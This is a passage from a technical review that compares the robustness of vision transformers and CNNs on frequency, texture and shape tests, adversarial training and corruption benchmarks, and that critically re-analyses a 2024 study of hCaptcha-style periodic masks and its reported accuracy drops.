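Later work mostly supports the contrast between the architectures. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a mathematical argument that attention can only act as a smoothing filter, and that the other parts of a ViT only slow the loss of fine detail. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies from ImageNet photographs lowers the accuracy of CNNs more than that of ViTs. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested adversarial CIFAR-10 images with their higher frequencies removed. The remaining low and middle frequencies still produced part of the attack's effect on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B (a ViT with a different training recipe), but not on CNNs.

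Other studies suggest that architecture is only part of the explanation. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured frequency sensitivity from the gradient of a model's error and found that it depended on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) separates frequency reliance from adversarial robustness in CNNs trained with brain data. A network's sensitivity to certain frequencies may therefore be a poor guide to its robustness.

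### Texture and shape

Park and Kim linked high frequencies to texture and low frequencies to shape, and concluded that convolutions favour texture and attention favours shape. The idea that CNNs favour texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Geirhos, Michaelis and their colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Given a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and no type of cat was among its top three answers. The same architecture learned to use shape when they trained it on photographs with altered textures, so the preference isn't built into convolution.

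Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the artificial texture also filled the background and carried colours and bits of outline. They instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 broad categories. Cutting an image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape. Applying a smoothing filter to the image weakened texture, and converting it to grey removed colour. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

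| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Weakened texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

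Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The comparison between columns is less reliable because the treatments weren't equally strong. By the team's measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds a regular grid of false edges, which could explain part of the basic ResNet50's collapse.

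Models in the same column received the same treatment, so their figures can be compared directly. Under the six-by-six shuffle, better training raised ResNet50's figure by 34 points and brought it within two points of the ViT, which has more than three times as many parameters. On this test, training mattered more than the choice between these two architectures.

Modern training doesn't necessarily protect a ResNet50 from masks, though. The ResNet50 that Zimmerli and colleagues used had higher clean accuracy than the one Yin and colleagues trained, so it probably had a more modern recipe. It still lost most of its correct answers under the fox's grid.

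Larger models do not divide neatly into texture users and shape users. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raises a model's shape score, even though the object's shape stays the same. Training with language seems to help. CLIP came closest to people in the table, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape on a small version of ImageNet. But large models that handle both images and text still have trouble recognizing shapes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), they did much better on the shapes of familiar objects than on abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both.

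### Predictions about density, alignment and colour

If false edges cause much of the damage, denser masks should be more harmful. When shapes shrink in proportion to the grid's spacing, going from four to seven per row leaves the coverage unchanged but increases the total length of the outlines by 75%. Zimmerli and colleagues' results mostly support this prediction. At 50% opacity, the denser triangle grid had a higher ASR for all 36 of their models, including Swin and ConvNeXt. With hexagons, the denser grid had a higher ASR for 33 models, but ViT-B/16 was among the three exceptions. Its ASR fell slightly, from 90.4% to 88.1%, so edge length alone doesn't determine the damage.

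The token derivation predicts that a ViT's accuracy should also depend on how the mask lines up with the patches, though not whether alignment helps or hurts. The closest existing evidence concerns patch size. Zimmerli and colleagues tested two large ViTs with the same training data, nearly the same architecture and 384-pixel input, one with 16-pixel patches and the other with 32-pixel patches:

| Mask at 50% opacity | ASR, 16-pixel patches | ASR, 32-pixel patches |
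|---|---|---|
| Triangles, 4 per row | 33.0% | 57.7% |
| Triangles, 7 per row | 52.8% | 89.0% |
| Hexagons, 4 per row | 66.6% | 85.4% |
| Hexagons, 7 per row | 89.2% | 98.5% |

Models with larger patches did worse each time, perhaps because each token mixes more of the mask with more of the photograph. However, the model with 32-pixel patches also had lower clean accuracy (81.0% against 85.0%) and did worse under random changes of hue, so it may be a weaker model overall.

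Neither this comparison nor the density results isolate the effect of alignment. A direct test would shift the same mask by a few pixels at a time, or vary its period in small steps around the patch size while keeping opacity and coverage fixed. For Swin, the test could also use a period equal to the width of the attention windows. The experimenter would have to draw the mask after resizing and cropping the photograph, since either step can destroy the alignment.

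Colour should matter because a coloured shape shifts red, green and blue by different amounts, and the first layer of either network weights them separately. Jabary's early tests, in which coloured masks did much more damage than monochrome ones, are consistent with this. The models in Burgert and colleagues' table lost less than 8% of their accuracy when colour was removed altogether. Wrong colours seem to do more damage than missing ones. When Zimmerli and colleagues shifted the hues of whole photographs at random, the ASR was 14.6% for ResNet50 and 18.8% for ViT-B/16. The two experiments used different images and class lists, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that ResNet50s trained on masked images performed well on new shapes but much less well on new colours.

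## The evidence that transformers are more robust than CNNs

Studies that call transformers more robust than CNNs have tested four kinds of change: small adversarial noise, everyday corruptions, missing patches and changed style. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, but the studies that made the claim in 2021 tended to present them together as a single strength. They relied on a handful of test sets derived from ImageNet's classes:

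- ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary test photographs at five strengths.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, embroidery and other depictions of the objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.
- Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the objects' overall shapes.

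Scores on ImageNet-C usually take the form of a mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a model with AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. A model that does as badly as AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The other test sets use plain accuracy.

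### The claims of 2021

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) compared ViTs of 86 to 632 million parameters with ResNets of 23 to 965 million. The models were pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. With the smallest training set, the ViTs did worse than ResNets of similar size on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and larger ViTs did no better than smaller ones. With 12.8 million images, most ViTs did better than similar-sized ResNets on ImageNet-C, but they needed 300 million to do better on ImageNet-A.

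Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested adversarial noise on 1,000 photographs, allowing changes of at most one brightness level out of 255. They used the one-step gradient method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the ViTs withstood this noise better than ResNets of the same size, although they did worse on corruptions. With 12.8 million training images, the ResNets did better under the one-step method and the ViTs did better under PGD.

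The most striking result comes from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 196 patches and blacked out some at random. The transformers they tested included DeiT, a version of the ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k, with heavy data augmentation. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-S classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while ResNet50, a CNN of nearly the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. With 80% blacked out, the best DeiT accuracy was about 60%, and the CNN's was zero. DeiT-B, a larger version, scored 37% with 90% blacked out.

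*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) used a stronger CNN from BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. In the main comparison, the BiT model had 388 million parameters and ViT-L/16 had 305 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViT-L/16 reached 28.10% accuracy on ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the BiT model's accuracy. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was also lower, at 45.45 compared with 58.27.

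Paul and Chen also blanked out square regions covering half of each image in a sample of 1,000. The ViT's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and BiT's from 79% to 52%, so BiT kept about two thirds of its accuracy. Naseer and colleagues arranged the blanks differently, and BiT had more parameters and training data than ResNet50. Still, the result shows that a CNN can classify many images correctly with half of each image blanked out.

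The same study provides evidence of how much training data matters. When ViT-B/16 was trained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k alone, its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R.

### Matching size and training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared models that differed in size and training. They trained a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a DeiT-S with 22 million, both on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs. The two had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

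To compare them under adversarial noise, Bai and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At a limit of 0.001, or a quarter of one brightness level, DeiT-S was somewhat more accurate than ResNet-50 (22.1% against 17.8%). At the usual limit of 4/255, both fell to zero. The team then used adversarial training, the standard defence, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly:

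$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner step looks for the noise $\delta$ that most increases the error $J$, and the outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error.

After this training, DeiT-S scored 35.50% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 26.41%. Bai and colleagues then changed only the ResNet's activation function. Like most CNNs, the ResNet had used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. They replaced it with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape that transformers normally use. This raised ResNet-50's score to 35.51%, closing the nine-point gap.

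Adversarial training of DeiT-S failed when strong data augmentation was present from the start, but worked when the team increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. It also worked with the ResNet's recipe, which has no strong augmentation, but accuracy under PGD was then 31.9%, compared with 40.3% with the gradual increase.

Differences in training also accounted for a gap under attacks that paste a few textured patches onto a photograph. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. ResNet-50 scored 49.1% when trained with CutMix, and 52.4% with a further augmentation method. DeiT's usual training may therefore also account for part of its lead in the missing-patch test, although Bai and colleagues did not repeat that test.

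DeiT-S stayed ahead on the shifted test sets. The table compares it with the standard ResNet-50 and with the best version the team found after trying different learning-rate schedules, optimizers and augmentations.

| | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best training | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
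| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's architecture was the main cause. But better training closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two sets, so training also had a substantial effect.

Their best evidence that architecture explains the transformers' robustness comes from distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 54.2, well behind its teacher. A DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 scored 49.3, better than its teacher's 55.6. The transformer's design seemed to explain the advantage, but the experiment couldn't show which part of it was responsible.

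### Building a more robust CNN

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, looked for that part. They trained all the models in their main comparison for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe and kept the amount of computation per image close to that of DeiT-S. One of their starting points was ResNet-DW, a modified ResNet with wider layers and cheaper filters. It matched DeiT-S on clean photographs but was much worse on ImageNet-C. They then borrowed three features from transformers:

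- The first layer reads the image in separate 16-pixel patches, as a ViT does, instead of sliding a small filter across it.
- Later filters cover 11 × 11 positions instead of 3 × 3, which lets distant parts of the image interact sooner.
- Each block has one activation layer and one normalization layer instead of three of each.

The last three rows of the table add these changes one after another.

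| | Clean | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-DW | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% | 29.1% |
| + 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% | 32.0% |
| + 11 × 11 filters | 79.0% | 18.8% | 42.5 | 45.2% | 32.4% |
| + fewer layers | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

The patches lowered the mCE by 5.8 points, out of a total improvement of 7.8, but also reduced clean accuracy by some amount. The effect depended on patch size, with 4-pixel patches raising the mCE slightly, to 51.2, and 8-pixel patches lowering it to 47.6. The larger filters lowered the mCE by another 1.8 points.

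Removing layers made little difference by that stage, but it can help more on its own. In another of the team's CNN designs, it lowered the mCE from 47.9 to 45.0, although keeping the wrong activation layer raised the mCE to about 65. With all three changes done well, the same design reached 40.9, better than DeiT-S, without any attention. A larger version, using about four times the computation, scored 35.1, compared with 37.9 for DeiT-B.

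This result narrows the earlier conclusion. Architecture affects robustness to shifted images, but the features that help aren't exclusive to transformers and can work without attention.

### Large models and test settings

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared published models, each trained with the recipe that suited it, rather than training them all the same way, and found "no clear winner". All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are nearly the same size, performed almost equally well. Swin-L led on ImageNet-A (59.5% against 58.2%), and ConvNeXt-L led on ImageNet-R (64.6% against 64.2%) and ImageNet-Sketch (50.1% against 48.9%). ViT-L/16 scored lower than both on all three datasets.

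Their supplementary results show how strongly ImageNet-A scores depend on things other than the choice between a CNN and a transformer:

- **Preparation of the test images.** A BiT model of the same size as Paul and Chen's scored 27.1% when Pinto and colleagues resized and cropped the photographs in the standard way, and 53.1% with the settings recommended for that model. ViT-L/16 scored 46.4% with its own recommended settings.
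- **Training data.** ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6% after learning from ImageNet-21k, but 35.8% after learning from ImageNet-1k alone.
- **Resolution.** ViT-L/16 rose from 46.4% to 63.1% when its fine-tuning and test images were 384 pixels on a side instead of 224.

The figures for BiT cast serious doubt on the 4.3-fold advantage. They can't be used to correct it exactly, because the ViT-L/16 that Pinto and colleagues used was also far more accurate than the one Paul and Chen used. ImageNet-A is a poor basis for such a ratio, since its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

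Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea that attention makes a network consider the whole image. They trained models on pictures that joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to find the right label. After training, replacing the photograph with a random one barely affected most models, but replacing the digit with a random one reduced every model to roughly the accuracy of guessing. Both the transformers and the CNNs had learned to use the digit, which was the easier cue, and largely ignored the photograph.

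Newer work compares design details rather than whole model families. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared pairs of publicly available models and attributed robustness against random noise to specific small design choices.

### Adversarially trained models in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since Bai and colleagues' experiment, mainly through larger models, longer training and stronger augmentation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four strong models on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255:

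| | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ranking follows size more closely than family. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the others, so its size, family or training could each explain its deficit against ViT-B/16. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a much fairer comparison because they have similar sizes and training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 photographs, and a different sample could easily shrink that lead. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes a similar result from a large benchmark by Liu and colleagues, in which large Swin models did best but large CNNs could achieve similar robustness with similar training.

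Smaller models still show a gap in some comparisons. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training and testing robust models, ViT-S/16 was 4.30 points more accurate under AutoAttack than a ResNet50 of similar size. This difference is less than half the gap that Bai and colleagues closed by changing the activation function, so details other than attention could explain it.

Even the best of these models misclassify more than a third of the photographs when the noise is at most four brightness levels. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their accuracy under attack averaged 46.69%, and their accuracy on clean images averaged 8.52 points below that of the same architectures with ordinary training.

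### Which results apply to periodic masks

Adversarial noise is the least similar to a periodic mask. It is faint, and its effect depends on the model. Noise that Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed for ViT-B/16 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-101 by only 2.5 points, and noise computed for the ResNet lowered the ViT's by 0.4 points. A mask can harm both models with the same pattern. Adversarial training at 4/255 prepares a network only for pixel changes far smaller than those a half-opaque shape can cause. The near tie between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of how they compare under a mask.

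Stylized images are also a poor match for masked ones. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original texture and preserves the object's shape, but a half-transparent mask leaves some texture visible and adds new outlines across the object. The ability to ignore texture also doesn't clearly separate transformers from CNNs. When Pinto and colleagues tested images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the CNN ConvNeXt-L identified the shape in 35.2% of cases, which put it between the transformers ViT-L/16 (47.2%) and Swin-L (30.1%).

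Missing patches resemble a mask more for a CNN than for a ViT. Naseer and colleagues' black squares coincided with the patches of most of their transformers, so no token in those models mixed image and overlay, as tokens do under a mask. The CNN does not divide the image into these patches. With half of the 196 patches black, an average image has about 183 borders between black and intact patches, each 16 pixels long. These borders are sharp false edges like those of a grid, though they are irregularly placed and the squares are opaque. ResNet50's collapse therefore suggests that masks could also harm CNNs, but DeiT's success is much weaker evidence that transformers are robust to masks.

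Of the four, everyday corruptions are the most similar to overlays because they are visible and aren't tailored to a model, but an average over many corruptions can hide the results for the relevant ones. Paul and Chen's ViTs did consistently better than their BiT models except on changes in contrast, and a blended mask reduces the photograph's contrast under each of its shapes. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, transformers are also more vulnerable than ResNets to changes in phase, the relative positions of the waves that make up an image.

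Paul and Chen ran one test with regular patterns, repeating Yin and colleagues' experiment by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 photographs. Across all the waves, the median error rate was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT, a CNN with more parameters and about ten times as much training data as ResNet-50, achieved about three quarters of the ViT's improvement over ResNet-50. The rates for BiT and the ViT are lower than their error rates on clean photographs in the test with blanked-out squares, so Paul and Chen may have counted errors differently here. Unlike masks, the waves had no sharp edges and didn't weaken the photograph beneath them.

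Patch size is another reason not to assume that results on corruptions carry over to masks. Wang and colleagues found that larger patches made their CNNs more robust to corruptions, but when Zimmerli and colleagues tested two large ViTs under masks, the one with larger patches did worse. The first study compared patches of 4 to 16 pixels and the second compared 16 with 32, so the best size may lie in between. A CNN that reads its input in patches should also be sensitive, like a ViT, to how a mask lines up with the patches, because that sensitivity begins in the first layer, before any attention.

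## The 2024 experiment with hCaptcha-style masks

In September 2024, Jabary and colleagues published measurements of how much accuracy large image models lose under periodic masks. They wanted patterns that would make any model fail, because a CAPTCHA service can't know which model an attacker will run. Two of the team had shown, with another colleague, that programs solve Google's reCAPTCHA image puzzles as well as people do. hCaptcha's puzzles were holding up better, and Jabary reports that open-source groups trying to build a solver for them had low success rates.

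The abstract reports that the masks lowered Acc@1 by more than 50 points for all models, and by 80 points for "supposedly robust models such as vision transformers". However, the full results don't show that transformers are more fragile than CNNs. With full-size photographs and circles at 50% opacity, the three models that lost the least accuracy were all transformers. The two that lost the most were almost certainly transformers too, and both CNNs came in between.

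### Images, masks and models

The team used three sets of photographs, which the paper describes as subsets of ImageNette:

- SubSet200 has 2,000 photographs at full resolution. The team kept only those that every model classified correctly, and tested opacities from 10% to 50%.
- SubSet500 has 5,000 photographs at full resolution, with opacities from 19% to 66%.
- ResizedAll has all of ImageNette's roughly 10,000 photographs, scaled down to 128 × 128 pixels, a standard size for CAPTCHAs. The opacities again run from 10% to 50%.

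Some of these numbers need correcting. The drops on SubSet200 correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,660 (for instance, 820 of 1,660 is 49.40%), so about 83% of the 2,000 photographs must have passed the filter. SubSet500 almost certainly had 500 images, because every drop is a multiple of 0.2 points, or one image in 500. With 5,000 images, about half of the hundred or so figures should have ended in an odd digit, but none does.

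It probably didn't come from ImageNette either. Jabary's thesis prints the same figures and says the photographs came from a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

The models must have chosen from far more than ten class names, even for ImageNette photographs. ConvNeXt's Acc@5 on the small photographs was 3.67% under circles at 50% opacity, while random guessing among ten names would give 50%.

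All three sets received the Circle, Diamond and Square masks at a fixed density, and SubSet500 also received Knit. The models included two CNNs, labelled ConvNeXt and ResNet, and several ViTs. The ViTs included EVA01 and EVA02, from a family with its own pre-training method. Jabary chose models that run on consumer hardware, since an attacker would want to solve CAPTCHAs on an ordinary machine.

### Drops by model and shape

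The table gives the drop in Acc@1, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| | Circles, 20%, full size | Circles, 50%, full size | Diamonds, 50%, full size | Circles, 50%, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 4.22 | 49.40 | 7.41 | 85.55 |
| ViT-L | 6.93 | 29.88 | 11.69 | 67.10 |
| EVA02 | 10.78 | 43.55 | 26.33 | 70.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 15.36 | 62.11 | 34.40 | 83.17 |
| ResNet | 19.70 | 59.94 | 68.73 | 80.14 |

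The full-size columns come from SubSet200, where every model starts at 100%, so each drop is also an attack success rate. The three transformers do better than the two CNNs in all of these columns, but their lead depends heavily on the mask's shape. At the same opacity and on the same photographs, ViT-H loses about 11 points less than ResNet under circles and 61 points less under diamonds.

Coverage probably explains part of the difference between shapes. A circle that touches all four sides of its square cell covers 79% of the cell, while a diamond that does so covers 50%. The actual masks nest their shapes and leave gaps, so their coverage will differ from these figures, and Jabary and colleagues don't report it. Coverage can't explain the whole difference, though, because ResNet loses more under diamonds than under circles.

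Jabary's thesis describes ResNet as an outlier, unusually sensitive to Diamond and Knit, and advises caution with ResNet's results. On SubSet500, however, ResNet lost the most under all four shapes at the lowest opacity, so its sensitivity to faint masks seems to apply across shapes. Under circles at 19% opacity, it lost 31.0 points, compared with 13.0 for ConvNeXt, the next worst.

Starting every model at 100% makes the drops easy to compare, but it slightly favours the stronger models. The set is limited to photographs that the weakest model can classify, and it contains nearly all of them, including the borderline cases. Stronger models can also classify harder photographs, but the filter removed those, so their results come from the easier part of their range.

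ViT-L had the best result of any model under circles, but Jabary and colleagues left it out of their main tables. Its lead is smaller when measured by the probability assigned to the correct class, which fell by an average of 42.2 points for ViT-L, 48.0 for EVA02 and 50.1 for ViT-H. Many of ViT-L's answers were therefore still right but by a smaller margin, and a slightly stronger mask might have changed them.

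### The headline figures

At full resolution and 50% opacity, no mask lowered every model's accuracy by more than 50 points. Circles came closest, but ViT-L, EVA02 and ViT-H each lost less than that. The headline result, a drop of more than 50 points for every model, requires a more opaque mask or smaller photographs. Circles at 66% opacity lowered accuracy by 63.4 to 80.2 points on SubSet500, depending on the model, and circles at 50% opacity lowered it by 67.10 to 91.09 points on the 128-pixel photographs. Squares also lowered every model's accuracy by more than 50 points in both settings, but diamonds did not.

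The 80-point figure for transformers matches a single model, ViT-H, in the last column of the SubSet500 results for circles:

| | 19% | 31% | 43% | 54% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 5.8 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| EVA01 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 33.0 | 49.2 | 65.0 |
| EVA02 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 31.4 | 50.4 | 63.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 13.0 | 33.6 | 51.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| ResNet | 31.0 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 |

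The two EVA models, which are also transformers, lost about 15 points less than ViT-H and slightly less than ConvNeXt. On the 128-pixel photographs, both CNNs and some other transformers lost more than 80 points.

Jabary and colleagues conclude that "machines have not caught up with humans – yet", but nobody measured how well people do at any of these settings. They acknowledge in their appendix that the images become harder for people at around 50%. The 128-pixel photographs may be harder still because they show less detail. Zimmerli and colleagues later tested people, but with a different mask, so there is still no human data for this experiment's comparison.

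### Floor effects

In the SubSet500 table, ViT-H loses the least accuracy at 19% opacity and the most at 66%, while ResNet does the opposite. The main reason is probably that ResNet has almost no correct answers left to lose at the higher opacity.

ResNet's drop barely grows after 43% opacity, and it reaches 63.4 points at 66% under both circles and squares. Two different masks would be unlikely to produce the same drop unless ResNet had almost no accuracy left to lose. Jabary and colleagues don't give the clean accuracies for SubSet500, but ResNet's was probably not much above 63.4%. Apple's *DFN5B CLIP ViT H 14 378*, the model card for what is very likely the same ViT-H, lists an accuracy of 84.2% on ImageNet. If ViT-H started near that level here, its 80.2-point drop left it with about 4%. In that case, both models were close to complete failure, and the 17-point difference between their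 drops mainly reflects ViT-H's higher clean accuracy.

This doesn't explain everything in the table. At 43% opacity, when none of the three models was near zero, ViT-H had lost 48.2 points and the EVA models about 32. ViT-H seems to have tolerated faint circles very well but more opaque ones less well than the EVA models did.

For the 128-pixel photographs, the clean accuracies are available, so one can work out what remained under circles at 50% opacity:

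| | Clean | Masked | Drop in points | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-L | 93.61% | 2.52% | 91.09 | 97.3% |
| ViT-H | 93.10% | 7.55% | 85.55 | 91.9% |
| RoBERTa-B | 84.61% | 0.30% | 84.31 | 99.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 84.75% | 1.58% | 83.17 | 98.1% |
| ResNet | 89.54% | 9.40% | 80.14 | 89.5% |
| EVA02 | 92.67% | 22.49% | 70.18 | 75.7% |
| ViT-L | 91.47% | 24.37% | 67.10 | 73.4% |

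RoBERTa-L started with the highest accuracy and had the largest drop. RoBERTa-B ended with the lowest accuracy, though its drop was only the third largest. ViT-H lost more points than ConvNeXt, but it kept nearly five times as much accuracy and did better by the measure in the last column.

ResNet's remaining 9.40% accuracy may not mean that the model still recognized the photographs. Its accuracy under circles was 13.10% at 30% opacity and 10.11% at 40%, so it was levelling off near 10%. Squares and diamonds at 50% opacity reduced it to 1.13% and 2.61%. One of ImageNette's ten classes is the golf ball, so a model that answered "golf ball" whenever circles covered the picture would be right about 10% of the time. This is a guess, since Jabary and colleagues don't list the wrong answers, but counting them would show whether it is right.

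### Smaller photographs

The same masks reduced accuracy much more on the 128-pixel photographs. With circles at 50% opacity, ViT-H's drop rose from 49.40 points at full size to 85.55, and ViT-L's more than doubled. Faint masks also became much more effective, with ResNet's drop under circles at 20% opacity rising from 19.70 to 63.53 points. Jabary and colleagues write that the Acc@1 drops were similar to those at full size, which these figures contradict.

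The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full-size test used only photographs that every model had classified correctly, and the small-size test used all of them. But the filter can't explain most of the change. Suppose that at full size, ViT-H had classified all 2,000 photographs correctly when clean and failed under the mask on every one of the 17% that the filter removed. Its drop would then have been

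$$0.83\times 49.40+17\approx 58\ \text{points}$$

which is still 27 points short of the drop on the small photographs. Unless the 2,000 photographs were very unusual, most of that remainder must come from the shrinking.

Shrinking alone does little harm, since ViT-H classified 93.10% of the small photographs correctly without a mask. The model takes a 378 × 378 input, so the software has to enlarge a 128 × 128 photograph about threefold in each direction, which adds no detail. A plausible explanation for the combined effect of shrinking and masking is that a model can normally use fine detail, such as fur or lettering, to make up for a damaged outline, and a clear outline to make up for missing detail, but a mask on a small photograph damages both. Testing this would require the same photographs at several sizes, with the mask scaled to match.

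The result is useful to a CAPTCHA service, which can choose its image size. A measurement of a mask's effect is also incomplete unless it includes the resolution, because the same circles can cause an 85-point drop on small photographs and a 49-point drop on full-size ones for the same model.

### Which models the team tested

For the models they label ResNet and ViT, Jabary and colleagues cite papers about ordinary image classifiers, but the full names they give mostly match CLIP models listed by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and distributes such models. The paper doesn't specify the weights, so this identification is based on the names. The table gives the likely image encoder behind each label, with the drops on full-size photographs at 50% opacity.

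| Label | Likely image encoder | Training images | Circles | Squares | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | ViT-H, 14-pixel patches, 378-pixel input | 5 billion | 49.40 | 31.45 | 7.41 |
| EVA02 | ViT-L, 14-pixel patches, 224-pixel input | 2 billion | 43.55 | 41.69 | 26.33 |
| RoBERTa-L | ViT-H, 14-pixel patches, 224-pixel input | 2 billion | 62.89 | 52.83 | 25.12 |
| RoBERTa-B | ViT-B, 32-pixel patches, 224-pixel input | 2 or 5 billion | 90.12 | 83.92 | 61.14 |
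| ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt-XXLarge | 2 billion | 62.11 | 55.90 | 34.40 |
| ResNet | Enlarged ResNet-50 | 400 million | 59.94 | 67.65 | 68.73 |

**ResNet** is short for "ResNet50x64". OpenCLIP lists a model called RN50x64, and its only weights are those of OpenAI's original CLIP. It is far larger than the standard ResNet50 that Zimmerli and colleagues used, and it was trained by a different method on over 300 times as many images, so the two sets of ResNet results aren't interchangeable. OpenAI also replaced the averaging step at the end of its CLIP ResNets with an attention layer, so the model isn't a pure CNN.

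**ViT-H.** The paper's appendix has separate rows for "Apple: ViT-H" and "ViT-H-14", but all 60 accuracy drops are identical in the two rows. They are probably the same model, since OpenCLIP lists only one set of weights, Apple's, under the name "ViT-H-14-378-quickgelu". Average confidence for the small photographs differs between the rows by up to 1.3 points, so the team may have run the model twice and copied one set of accuracies. Either way, the identical accuracy drops aren't a replication. The thesis has only one ViT-H.

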